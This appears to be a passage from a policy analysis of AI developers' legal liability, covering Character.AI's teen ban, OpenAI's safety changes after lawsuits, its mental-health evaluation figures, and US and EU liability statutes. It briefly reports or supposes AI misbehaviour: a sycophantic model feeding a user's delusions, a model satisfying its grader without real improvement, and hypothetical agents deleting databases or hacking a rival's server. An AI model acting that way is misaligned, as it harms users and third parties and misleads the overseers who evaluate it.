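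Character.AI said it had acted in response to news reports and regulators' questions about how open-ended chat might affect teenagers, "even when content controls work perfectly". By that reasoning, making the model behave better would not have been enough. Futurism pointed out that the company didn't mention the lawsuits or cite any internal safety research. The law firm Morrison Foerster (2025) inferred from the timing that legal pressure was a motive.

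Character.AI was also under pressure from regulators and legislators. In September the Federal Trade Commission had ordered Character.AI, OpenAI and five other companies to explain how they protected children from their chatbots. California had just passed a law on companion chatbots, and the day before Character.AI announced its ban on minors, two US senators had announced a bill that would require one. If the company expected a legal ban anyway, it gave up less by imposing its own early.

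With the ban, Character.AI cut back its risky business instead of running it more carefully, which fits Shavell's argument about strict liability. The judge in *Garcia* had let the strict liability claims go ahead five months earlier. The ban was already in force when the company and Google agreed in principle to settle with the families in January 2026 (Fortune, 2026), so it can't have been a concession won in that settlement.

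Bloomberg Government's *Character.AI Age Limit Sparks Doubt It Will Solve Chatbot Issues* (2025) reports that child safety advocates praised the ban, but that it also raised doubts about how the company would verify ages and about wider harms from chatbots. A bioethics professor at Berkeley warned that some children might be at risk of suicide when they lost their chatbots, and asked the state to issue a public warning. The company told KQED that it was phasing in the ban for that reason and giving users lists of mental health resources (*AI Safety Expert Warns Parents to Watch Kids*). Kentucky sued in January, and its Attorney General alleges that the ban is incomplete because a newer feature called Stories still lets minors set up explicit and romantic scenes between characters.

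### OpenAI after the *Raine* suit

OpenAI published *Helping people when they need it most* (2025) on 26 August, just after the first news of the Raines' suit (Edwards, 2025). The company had planned to write more after its next major update, but said "recent heartbreaking cases" made it important to do so sooner. It promised parental controls, easier access to emergency services and stronger safeguards in long conversations.

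A critic in Psychiatric Times (2025) asked whether anyone should trust these promises, given the company's record. OpenAI kept the one about parents on 29 September, 34 days after the post, when it let them link their accounts to a teenager's, set hours when ChatGPT is unavailable and turn off its memory. If OpenAI's systems detect possible self-harm, trained staff review the case and contact the parents if they see signs of acute distress. The Raines complain that nobody did this for Adam. These protections apply only if the teenager accepts the parent's invitation to link accounts, and a teenager who is hiding something may refuse.

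In *Introducing parental controls* (2025), OpenAI credited advice from the children's advocacy group Common Sense Media and from the attorneys general of California and Delaware. Both attorneys general were also reviewing OpenAI's plan to restructure its business, which gave them leverage over the company that did not depend on damages.

In the same weeks, OpenAI tested a system that moves sensitive messages to a reasoning model, which works through a problem before answering. OpenAI had found in tests that these models follow safety rules more consistently, according to its *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* (2025). Some people who had chosen GPT-4o objected to the switching. Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, replied that it was temporary and happened one message at a time (quoted in Willison, 2025). Routing is a control around the model because it sends risky messages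 to another model without changing GPT-4o.

OpenAI also worked on alignment. On 3 October it updated GPT-5 itself with help from more than 170 clinicians, some of whom wrote ideal replies or rated the model's replies. In December it updated its Model Spec with principles for users aged 13 to 17 (OpenAI, *Updating our Model Spec with teen protections*, 2025).

After the Tumbler Ridge shooting, OpenAI's new measures increasingly dealt with adults and with violence. The trusted contact feature, introduced in May 2026, lets an adult choose someone for OpenAI to notify if its systems and reviewers see signs of danger. It might have helped the adults whose families sued in November 2025, but only if they had signed up for it. Also in May 2026, OpenAI described "safety summaries", meant to help ChatGPT recognise risks that become clear only over time. In its tests, users had no meaningful preference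 between everyday replies with and without the summaries. If that holds up, the summaries have very little downside for ordinary users, and a developer would struggle to justify leaving them out.

ChatGPT for Teens mostly combines tools that OpenAI had introduced over the previous year. It reminds teenagers to take a break after 90 minutes of use within three hours, and lets them or their parents set "Quiet Hours", according to NBC Palm Springs' *OpenAI Launches 'ChatGPT for Teens' With New Youth Safety Protections* (2026). OpenAI also strengthened its measures to stop ChatGPT expressing personal feelings towards users. The time controls are weaker than those Meta accepted eight days later, because teenagers can ignore a reminder, whereas only a parent can lift Meta's two-hour limit.

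### How much ChatGPT improved

In October 2025, OpenAI estimated that 0.15 percent of ChatGPT's weekly users had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) also estimates the shares with signs of possible psychosis or mania and of unusually strong emotional attachment to the chatbot. ChatGPT had more than 900 million weekly users by February 2026, according to OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026). If the October shares still held, about 1.35 million people a week showed signs of suicidal planning or intent, and 630,000 showed signs of possible psychosis or mania.

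These figures don't show that ChatGPT made anyone ill, since any population that large includes many people in distress. They are also rough because, as OpenAI warns, even an accurate test for a very rare condition may flag more healthy people than sick ones.

OpenAI measured the October update in three ways. It estimated how often the model's replies in real use fell short of the behaviour OpenAI wanted. It asked clinicians to compare replies from the new model and GPT-4o on more than 1,800 difficult examples. It also ran automated tests on over 1,000 difficult conversations in each category.

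| Measure | Psychosis and mania | Suicide and self-harm | Emotional reliance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weekly users showing signs | 0.07% | 0.15% | 0.15% |
| Fall in poor replies in real use | 65% | 65% | About 80% |
| Fall in poor replies compared with GPT-4o, as clinicians judged them | 39% | 52% | 42% |
| Replies that passed the automated test, August version of GPT-5 | 27% | 77% | 50% |
| Replies that passed the automated test, October version | 92% | 91% | 97% |

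The automated test showed a larger improvement than the clinicians found. On psychosis and mania, the failure rate in the automated test fell by almost 90 percent, from 73 to 8 percent, while the clinicians saw a drop of about 40 percent. The clinicians might have been expected to find the larger improvement, because they compared the new model with GPT-4o, which OpenAI had already called worse in mental health emergencies than the first GPT-5, the automated test's baseline. The examples differed, which may explain part of the gap. But OpenAI also used the same written guides to train the model and to grade it, and a model can learn to satisfy a grader without improving as much in a psychiatrist's judgment.

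The clinicians' ratings are also limited, because the clinicians agreed with one another only 71 to 77 percent of the time about whether a reply was acceptable. The new model and other safeguards together reduced poor replies about suicide in real use, so the drop doesn't measure the effect of retraining alone.

OpenAI reported over 95 percent reliability on a set of long conversations chosen because they were likely to go wrong. The Raines' case depends on the model's failures in long conversations, so this result is encouraging. But OpenAI gave no matching figures for how often the model refused harmless requests or for what happened to users afterwards, and a model might give better replies without preventing many deaths.

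Outside testing has been less favorable. In October 2026, Common Sense Media called ChatGPT for Teens an "unacceptable risk" after finding failures in five key areas (Bonifacic, 2026, *Child safety group calls ChatGPT for Teens an unacceptable risk*). A year earlier, the same group had helped OpenAI with its parental controls and called them "a good starting point". Its verdict doesn't contradict OpenAI's figures, because a chatbot can fail much less often than it used to and still fail too often for a 13-year-old.

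### Looser rules for adults

OpenAI loosened some restrictions while it tightened others. In August 2025, before the Raines sued, it withdrew GPT-4o, the model that most of the lawsuits concern, and then brought it back for paying users who complained. They had grown attached to its people-pleasing style, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI is retiring GPT-4o and three other legacy models tomorrow* (2026). OpenAI kept GPT-4o available for more than five months after the Raines sued and relied on routing to move sensitive conversations to other models.

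When OpenAI (2026) announced GPT-4o's removal from ChatGPT, it cited low usage and didn't mention the lawsuits. Only 0.1 percent of users still chose the model each day. Litigation may have contributed, because a company that keeps offering a model after hearing that it is dangerous risks punitive damages. But the removal is poor evidence that liability can make a developer give up a model people love, since so few users still chose GPT-4o and other companies could still build apps on it.

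In the same announcement, OpenAI promised to deal with "unnecessary refusals and overly cautious or preachy responses", and said it was working on a version of ChatGPT for adults. Sam Altman had said in October that the company would relax its mental health restrictions. Age estimates help OpenAI loosen the rules for adults while giving suspected minors more protection. The estimates use signals such as the times of day when someone is active. OpenAI's *Our approach to age prediction* (2026) explains that adults who are misjudged can prove their age with a selfie. The company also said the system lets it "treat adults like adults", and Reuters' *OpenAI introduces global age prediction feature on ChatGPT to identify minor accounts* (2026) reported that OpenAI was preparing to allow adult content.

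This combination makes financial sense for a company facing lawsuits, because a jury is likely to be most sympathetic when the victim is a child. It may also reduce needless refusals for adults who were never at risk. But three of the four people whose deaths led to suits in November 2025 were adults. If the looser rules also apply to distressed adults, OpenAI will have shifted some of the danger from children to them.

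### An account that a judge kept closed

In April 2026 a San Francisco judge gave OpenAI direct instructions in the case brought by the stalking victim who accuses it of negligent entrustment. She alleges that GPT-4o fed her former boyfriend's delusions and helped him write dozens of fake psychological reports about her. According to her complaint, OpenAI's systems closed his account in August 2025 after flagging it for "Mass Casualty Weapons", but the company then decided this was a mistake and restored it. She says she later reported him to OpenAI, which called her report "extremely serious and troubling" but did nothing.

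Police arrested the man in January 2026 on charges that included communicating a bomb threat. A court found him unfit to stand trial but later ordered his release because of a procedural failure by the state. In the *Doe OpenAI Ex Parte Application for TRO 4.10.2026* (2026), the woman's lawyers then sought an emergency order to bar him from all OpenAI products and make the company check that he had not opened new accounts.

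On 13 April, Judge Harold Kahn ordered OpenAI to keep an alleged stalker's ChatGPT account suspended until a hearing on 6 May and to give the plaintiff's lawyers the chat logs, according to Bloomberg Government's *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says* (2026). OpenAI had already suspended the account on 8 April, the day before she sued. The company said it acted when it first learned of the situation, which is hard to reconcile with her claim that she had reported it earlier. The order stopped OpenAI from reopening the account, which she says it had done before.

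OpenAI argued that the order might violate the man's First Amendment rights, citing a 2017 case in which the Supreme Court struck down a law keeping sex offenders off social media. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Court Orders OpenAI to Cut off (for 3 Weeks) ChatGPT Access* (2026) raises the same concern, partly because the man was not a party to the case and nobody heard his side. An emergency order can protect someone within days, which a damages award cannot do. But this order covered only one user and gave OpenAI no reason to train a model that would respond differently to the next one.

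### Whether the lawsuits caused the changes

OpenAI wrote in February 2026 that it would keep improving its technology "independent of any litigation". It would probably have written this whatever its motives, since plaintiffs could use an admission that their lawsuits had forced a change. The dates of the changes are better evidence of whether lawsuits prompted them, but that evidence is mixed.

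Much of the work began before the Raines sued. OpenAI says it started building tools for families and assembling a council of experts on wellbeing earlier in 2025. When it launched GPT-5 in early August, it noted that it was already working on better tests for emotional distress, according to OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025). The *Raine* suit may well have brought some launches forward. But the threat of liability predates that suit, and OpenAI's lawyers presumably read the *Garcia* ruling in May 2025.

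OpenAI's work on delusions is harder to credit to the lawsuits. OpenAI had retrained GPT-5 to handle psychosis and mania by 3 October 2025, and on 27 October it added such emergencies to the standard safety tests for future models. Hannah Madden, Allan Brooks and Jacob Irwin didn't sue over their delusions until November. OpenAI may have expected such suits, but it had other reasons to act, including its embarrassment over the sycophantic update in April.

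Anthropic has faced no publicly known suit over a user's suicide, yet it scans conversations for talk of self-harm, tries to detect minors and has trained Claude to be less sycophantic. This suggests that a developer can do such work without being sued itself. But Anthropic can read the complaints against its rivals, and it may have acted partly to avoid similar suits. Comparing it with OpenAI therefore doesn't show whether lawsuits caused OpenAI's changes either.

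State officials have also pressured companies that haven't been sued. In December 2025, 42 attorneys general urged more than a dozen technology companies to strengthen their safeguards against sycophancy and delusional output, according to Bloomberg Government's *Character.AI Hit With First State Kids’ Chatbot Harm Suit* (2026). By May 2026, some companies had begun changing their practices to prepare for possible investigations, according to Bloomberg Government's *Kentucky Lawsuit Offers Blueprint for States to Sue AI Chatbots* (2026). Companies that haven't been sued are therefore a poor proxy for companies that don't fear liability.

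Developers have also worked on dangers that have produced few or no injured plaintiffs, such as models that deceive their overseers or help an expert build a weapon. This suggests that lawsuits don't drive all of their safety work. In 2026 OpenAI previewed a way to detect serious abuse by the business customers with the strictest privacy requirements, whose data it does not retain. It and Anthropic also published accounts of their agents' misbehaviour. Fear of regulation, concern for reputation and employees' own worries about catastrophe probably explain more of this work than damages do.

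Lawsuits may still affect which problems companies address first. OpenAI applied its safety summaries to self-harm and violence against others, the subjects of most of the suits against it, and wrote that it might later explore similar methods for biology and cyber security. Liability could explain that order, but OpenAI might have chosen the same order without the lawsuits if suicidal users are far more common than bioterrorists.

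The strongest evidence that lawsuits changed companies' behavior comes from parental controls. OpenAI launched parental alerts within five weeks of a complaint about their absence, and began alerting parents when their children were banned for violence after families sued over a shooting. Retraining is harder to connect to any one lawsuit because it takes longer and draws on research that was already under way. OpenAI's internal records would be much better evidence than its announcements. Budgets and staffing plans showing that engineers were moved to work on these changes in the weeks after 26 August 2025 would greatly strengthen the case for deterrence. The families may get such records in discovery, but the public may never see them if the cases settle.

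## How new statutes widen or narrow developers' liability

Judges made most of the rules that the chatbot cases depend on, and a legislature can change any of them. Some recent statutes and bills make developers easier to sue, for example by calling software a product or removing a defence. Others would protect developers that publish safety reports, or stop states from imposing liability for certain harms. Any pending federal bill will lapse if the current US Congress does not pass it before its term ends on 3 January 2027.

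| Measure | What it changes in a claim | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| EU Product Liability Directive | Label and burden of proof | Adopted in 2024; national laws due by 9 December 2026 |
| California AB 316 | Removes a defence | In force since January 2026 |
| California SB 243 | Creates a claim and a written standard | In force since January 2026 |
| AI LEAD Act | Label, and a claim under federal law | Introduced in September 2025; no later vote found |
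| No Section 230 Immunity for AI Act | Removes a defence | Blocked in the Senate after its introduction in 2023 |
| SAFE AI Act | Creates liability to third parties | Discussion draft |
| White House framework | Bars state liability for other people's unlawful use | Recommendation to Congress |
| Great American AI Act | Overrides some state laws for three years | Discussion draft from June 2026 |
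| RISE Act | Immunity in return for disclosure | Introduced in 2025; no later vote found |
| Illinois SB 3444 | Immunity for some catastrophes | No sign of passage found |

### Software as a product in the EU

The EU adopted product liability rules in 1985 and updated them in 2024, according to the European Commission's *Liability for defective products*. The new directive names software, including AI systems, as a product, so European courts won't have to decide whether software is a product, the question on which Judges Conway and Kuhl disagreed. Claimants have to show that the product lacked the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires, but they don't have to prove carelessness. This standard is close to California's consumer expectations test. The directive also treats medically recognised psychological damage as an injury, so it could cover a user who became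 delusional.

The directive treats software as a product, but its preamble excludes information, so whether a chatbot's words are covered is still open to argument. In 2021 the EU's Court of Justice rejected a product liability claim by a woman who had followed a newspaper's advice to leave grated horseradish on her skin for two to five hours, when the writer had meant minutes. A developer could compare a chatbot's wrong medical answer to that column, while the claimant would reply that the defect lies in the software that produced the answer.

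The rules on proof in the EU's new Product Liability Directive may help claimants more than its classification of software as a product. Most European courts have nothing like American discovery, but under the directive a judge can order a developer to disclose evidence if the claim is plausible. If the developer refuses, the court must presume that the product was defective. The court must also presume a defect or a causal link if technical complexity makes it excessively difficult to prove and the claimant has shown that it is likely. The developer can rebut these presumptions. Developers also remain liable for defects introduced by their own updates, which avoids the American problem of deciding when a model left its maker's control.

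ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) explains that a company selling an AI agent under its own brand will be liable without fault for harm to people, but not for money the agent loses. If an agent buys the wrong shares, the customer will still have to rely on the contract or prove fault.

The new rules cover products placed on the market after 9 December 2026, so the old rules still apply to earlier models. This should matter less each year because developers replace their models so often. Each member state also has to write the directive into national law by the same date, and a search in early December found no list of those that had. Missing the deadline could hurt claimants. A directive doesn't bind a private company directly, so someone injured in a late country might have to sue under the old national law.

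The EU had also planned a second directive to help people prove negligence by AI companies, including for losses that product liability doesn't cover, but the European Commission withdrew the proposal. In *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*, Jahangir (2026) talks with Brando Benifei, a member of the European Parliament, about the gaps this left. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* that the centrist groups allied with the Commission's president disagree about bringing such rules back.

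### Two California statutes

California's AB 316 prevents a defendant that developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously. The defendant can still dispute causation and foreseeability, or argue that someone else was at fault. The statute therefore has little effect on OpenAI's defence in *Raine*, where the company argues that the user was at fault. It matters more for agents, because a company whose agent deletes a database can't escape liability by saying that the agent acted on its own.

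SB 243 creates a new kind of claim against operators of companion chatbots. It mainly requires them to have protocols for preventing a crisis, make disclosures to users, and take measures against sexually explicit content involving minors (Tran, 2026, *Design Obligation or Third-Party Liability?*). Someone injured by a violation can sue for the greater of their actual loss or $1,000 per violation, plus lawyers' fees. The fees and the minimum award make lawyers more willing to take cases over smaller injuries. If a violation injured 100,000 people, the minimum would come to $100 million, although arbitration clauses might stop them from suing together.

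Under SB 243, a family can also avoid much of the argument over what a safer design would have been, because it can show instead that the company had no crisis protocol. But an operator can meet most of the statute's duties with filters, notices and crisis-line referrals, so it has little legal reason under SB 243 to retrain a model that is merely sycophantic.

California has been more cautious about liability for the most advanced models. *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* (Winshell, 2025) reports that the state's 2025 AI safety law lost its liability provisions before it passed, after lobbying by the technology industry. New York and Illinois have also enacted laws on these models. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes all three as laws about transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. These laws may still help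 injured people indirectly, because a plaintiff can compare what a developer did with the safety framework it published.

### Bills that would make suits easier

The AI LEAD Act, from Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley, would classify AI systems as products throughout the US and let injured people bring product liability claims under federal law. It would also require foreign developers to appoint a US agent to receive lawsuits. This would remove one obstacle to suing a Chinese company that publishes its model weights, but collecting damages would still be difficult.

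Hawley had earlier tried to exclude generative AI from Section 230, but the Senate blocked his bill after Senator Ted Cruz objected (Nolan, 2025, *Section 230 protected social media companies from legal responsibility for misinformation*). For an ordinary chatbot reply, the bill would mostly have confirmed what courts seem likely to decide anyway, that Section 230 does not protect it. But the bill would also have removed protection whenever the conduct at issue involved a service's use of generative AI. A social network might have lost its protection for a user's post because it used a generative model to recommend the post.

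Newer proposals focus on agents and on people who never used them. In October 2026 Representative Lori Trahan released a draft of the CLAIM Act, which would make it easier for third parties to sue AI developers (Wu 2026, *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*). Senators from both parties have proposed civil and criminal liability for the makers and users of advanced models, partly in response to cyberattacks by rogue agents (Law360, *Senate Panel Seeks To Hold AI Giants Liable For Rogue Hacks*).

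The draft SAFE AI Act would hold developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties. Its three sponsors released the text on 2 December 2026, according to Targeted News Service. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) notes that one sponsor is a Republican and that most of the bill's measures would take 18 months to start.

This draft comes closer than the others to rewarding investment in alignment. Liability arises when a model does something nobody intended, which is roughly what alignment research tries to prevent. A developer could also reduce its exposure by limiting what its agents can reach, which would be useful too. It will be hard to decide whose intentions count. If a user tells an agent to get a report "by any means", and the agent breaks into a rival's server, the developer will argue that the user intended it.

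The Future of Life Institute (2026), an advocacy group, has drafted model bills for state legislatures, including a more radical one that would impose strict liability for catastrophic harm without proof of negligence or even of a defect. It would also prohibit forced arbitration and liability waivers. Victims would not have to argue about what a better model would have looked like, but the bill would not give a developer the money to pay for a trillion-dollar disaster.

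### Other people's unlawful use

On 20 March 2026 the White House published a legislative framework for Congress. As Tran explains, it recommends that states should not hold developers liable for illegal acts that other people commit with their models. It would still let states enforce their fraud, consumer protection and child safety laws.

A developer of a general-purpose model can't investigate every customer, and much of what helps a criminal also helps a chemistry student. Making the developer pay for its users' crimes would encourage it to refuse to help either one. Companies that sell hammers don't pay for burglaries committed with them, and the person who chose to commit the crime is the obvious one to blame.

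This argument is weaker when the design made the crime more likely. Tran points out that the user and the developer both shape what a model writes, so it is hard to separate the design from the user's conduct. She expects that states would respond to such a rule by writing narrow duties, such as requiring a crisis protocol, because a developer could challenge a broader duty to monitor users as liability for what users do.

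Congress gave gun makers a similar protection in 2005. People can still sue over a gun's defective design, but if someone deliberately fired it while committing a crime, the statute treats the crime as the only cause of the injury. A similar rule for AI would probably end the suits over the Florida State University and Tumbler Ridge shootings, and the suit by Suzanne Adams's estate. The Raines' claim would survive, since suicide is not a crime. By Polinsky and Shavell's reasoning, the rule would block the wrong claims, because it would stop strangers from suing but still let customers sue.

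### Federal override of state law

Congress can also override, or preempt, state law. In June 2026, Representatives Obernolte and Trahan released a draft bill, the Great American AI Act, that would do so for three years (Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026)). It would stop states from making or enforcing laws "targeting the development of AI models" (quoted in Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard*).

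Whether a federal statute that overrides state law also blocks injury suits can depend on a word or two. In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), a patient sued after a catheter burst during a heart procedure. Federal regulators had approved the catheter, and a federal statute barred states from adding "requirements" of their own. The Supreme Court held that the duties behind his claims, including the one for defective design, were such requirements, so the statute blocked those claims.

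The phrase in the Great American AI Act looks narrower, since ordinary product liability law covers products of all kinds and doesn't target AI. A developer could still argue that a verdict condemning its training methods amounts to state control of model development, but that argument would be harder to make about a missing age check. An ambiguous override could therefore protect training decisions while leaving companies liable for the controls around the model.

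The case for letting federal law override state law is strongest where states impose incompatible requirements. A developer usually trains one model for the whole country. If a jury in Ohio holds the developer liable for failing to alert a parent and a court in Oregon holds it liable for breaching a teenager's privacy, there may be no design that satisfies both. A single federal rule would remove the conflict and spare small companies from tracking fifty sets of rules.

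But Congress might remove the state remedy without providing an adequate federal one. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, calls the Great American AI Act the best federal safety framework yet proposed for frontier AI, but thinks its sweeping override of state laws makes it harmful overall. A coalition letter published by Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) asks the Senate for a federal minimum that states can exceed. A Senate draft reported in September would instead combine a duty of care for AI companies with an override of state AI laws, according to Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*. How much that exchange would help an injured person depends on whether they could sue under the federal duty or would have to wait for an agency to enforce it.

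Congress could also override new AI statutes while leaving tort law alone. The *Artificial Intelligence Transparency and Innovation Act of 2025*, a bill drafted by Ball (2025), would create a three-year national "learning period" to avoid a patchwork of state rules and would reinforce the common law as a way to hold AI companies accountable.

Support for overriding state AI laws has weakened. Hashim and colleagues count three serious federal bills on frontier AI, including a revised one from Trahan, and none would override stronger state laws. A 2026 release from Congresswoman Sara Jacobs' office, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, describes the SAFE AI Act as "a floor – not a ceiling".

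### Immunity in return for safety reports

A safe harbour protects a company from liability if it meets conditions set in advance. Senator Cynthia Lummis's RISE Act was the first stand-alone bill to offer AI developers a safe harbour in return for disclosing how they train and specify their models, according to VentureBeat (2025). It mainly concerns AI that doctors, lawyers and other professionals use in their work, so it would not have helped OpenAI in the Raines' lawsuit.

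Illinois SB 3444, which OpenAI supported, would shield developers from liability if their models helped cause at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in property damage. To qualify, a developer must have published safety, security and transparency reports and must not have acted intentionally or recklessly. A careless developer that had published the reports could therefore owe damages for an accident that killed 99 people but not for one that killed 100.

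A large developer could pay for a $1 billion accident several times over, but the bill would remove its financial reason to do more to prevent one than avoid recklessness. The bill's supporters could answer that no developer could pay for the worst disasters anyway, so the public gives up little and gets useful reports in exchange, but that argument doesn't apply to accidents a developer could pay for.

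### What each rule rewards

The effect of a safe harbour depends on its conditions, as the earlier deterrence example shows. A developer that expected to pay for half the harm spent $10 million on safety, leaving $60 million of harm, for a total expected bill of $40 million. Suppose a statute offers it full immunity for publishing reports that cost $1 million. The developer publishes the reports and stops spending on safety, and the harm rises to $100 million. If the statute instead requires the full $25 million of precautions, the developer still accepts, because that is less than $40 million, and the harm falls to $35 million.

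A demanding safe harbour can work better than weak liability, but an easy one can work much worse. Even a demanding safe harbour needs enough liability behind it to make developers want its protection. A developer that expected to pay for only a fifth of the harm would face a bill of $20 million, so it wouldn't spend $25 million to qualify.

The best argument for a safe harbour is that a developer with immunity can test for dangers without worrying that a plaintiff will use the results. But it is hard to write the standard that developers must meet to get immunity. OpenAI has proposed a federal framework built on severe-risk evaluations and outside audits, but the Institute for Security and Technology (2026) objects that these depend on methods that don't yet exist. A legislature that can't describe good alignment training will probably require developers to produce documents instead.

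Safe harbours can also weaken insurance. The Institute for Law & AI's *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group* (2025) argues that if developers aren't liable for the harm they cause, their premiums will no longer reflect how dangerous their models are, even if a state makes them buy cover.

Open-ended liability gives a developer a reason to do more than any written standard requires. The Institute for Law & AI wants laboratories to ask what would make their systems safe, rather than what the rules require. It answers the complaint that strict liability would stifle innovation by arguing that developers would only have to pay for the harm they cause. That argument is good when a developer earns most of the value its model creates, but weaker when most of the benefit goes to other people, as in Ramakrishnan's coding example. Juries are also unpredictable, and a developer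 that can't tell what would have satisfied one may withdraw a useful product.

A presumption of defect can give developers a reason to keep good records of their testing. Suppose a developer faces $50 million of claims, and claimants win 20 percent of them if it has kept few records and 40 percent if it has kept good ones. Good records then add $10 million to its expected damages. If the court instead presumes a defect unless the developer can show otherwise, claimants might win 80 percent of the time when records are few and still 40 percent when they are good. Keeping good records then saves the developer $20 million. These figures are invented, but they show how the EU's rule could reverse the incentive to stay ignorant, which worries Ramakrishnan.

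The presumption has a gap when a developer never ran a test, because there are no results to withhold. A claimant would then have to rely on the rule about technical complexity and first show that a defect was likely. There is also a risk of unfairness, since a careful developer may be unable to prove that a safe model was safe, and would then pay for injuries it didn't cause.

### Small developers

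Written standards are hardest on small companies because much of the cost of complying is fixed. A $2 million audit would take 40 percent of the annual revenue of a start-up that brings in $5 million. Anthropic took in that much every 16 minutes in the third quarter of 2026. Strict liability adjusts better to a company's size, because a chatbot with few users usually injures few people. But a single death could bankrupt a start-up, and that risk may deter careful companies from entering the market more than careless ones.

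Slater (2026) observes in *Supporting Openness & Safety* that many safety proposals assume one company builds a product and controls what happens to it afterwards, which isn't the case when developers publish their weights. Slater adds that open-source developers persuaded California legislators to change rules that didn't fit them. The EU's directive exempts free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity. The exemption protects a hobbyist, but not a business that puts the hobbyist's model into a paid app.

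Companies that build apps on another developer's model may gain from wider liability. The Future of Life Institute's product liability bill would cancel contracts that shift a frontier developer's liability to its business customers, according to its one-page summary. The developer would count as the manufacturer unless a third party had altered the model substantially and unforeseeably. Removing safety training from published weights is common enough to be foreseeable, so the original developer could remain liable for the altered copy. But because the bill allows joint and several liability, a victim might be able to collect the whole award from the app maker if the developer was abroad and couldn't be made to pay.
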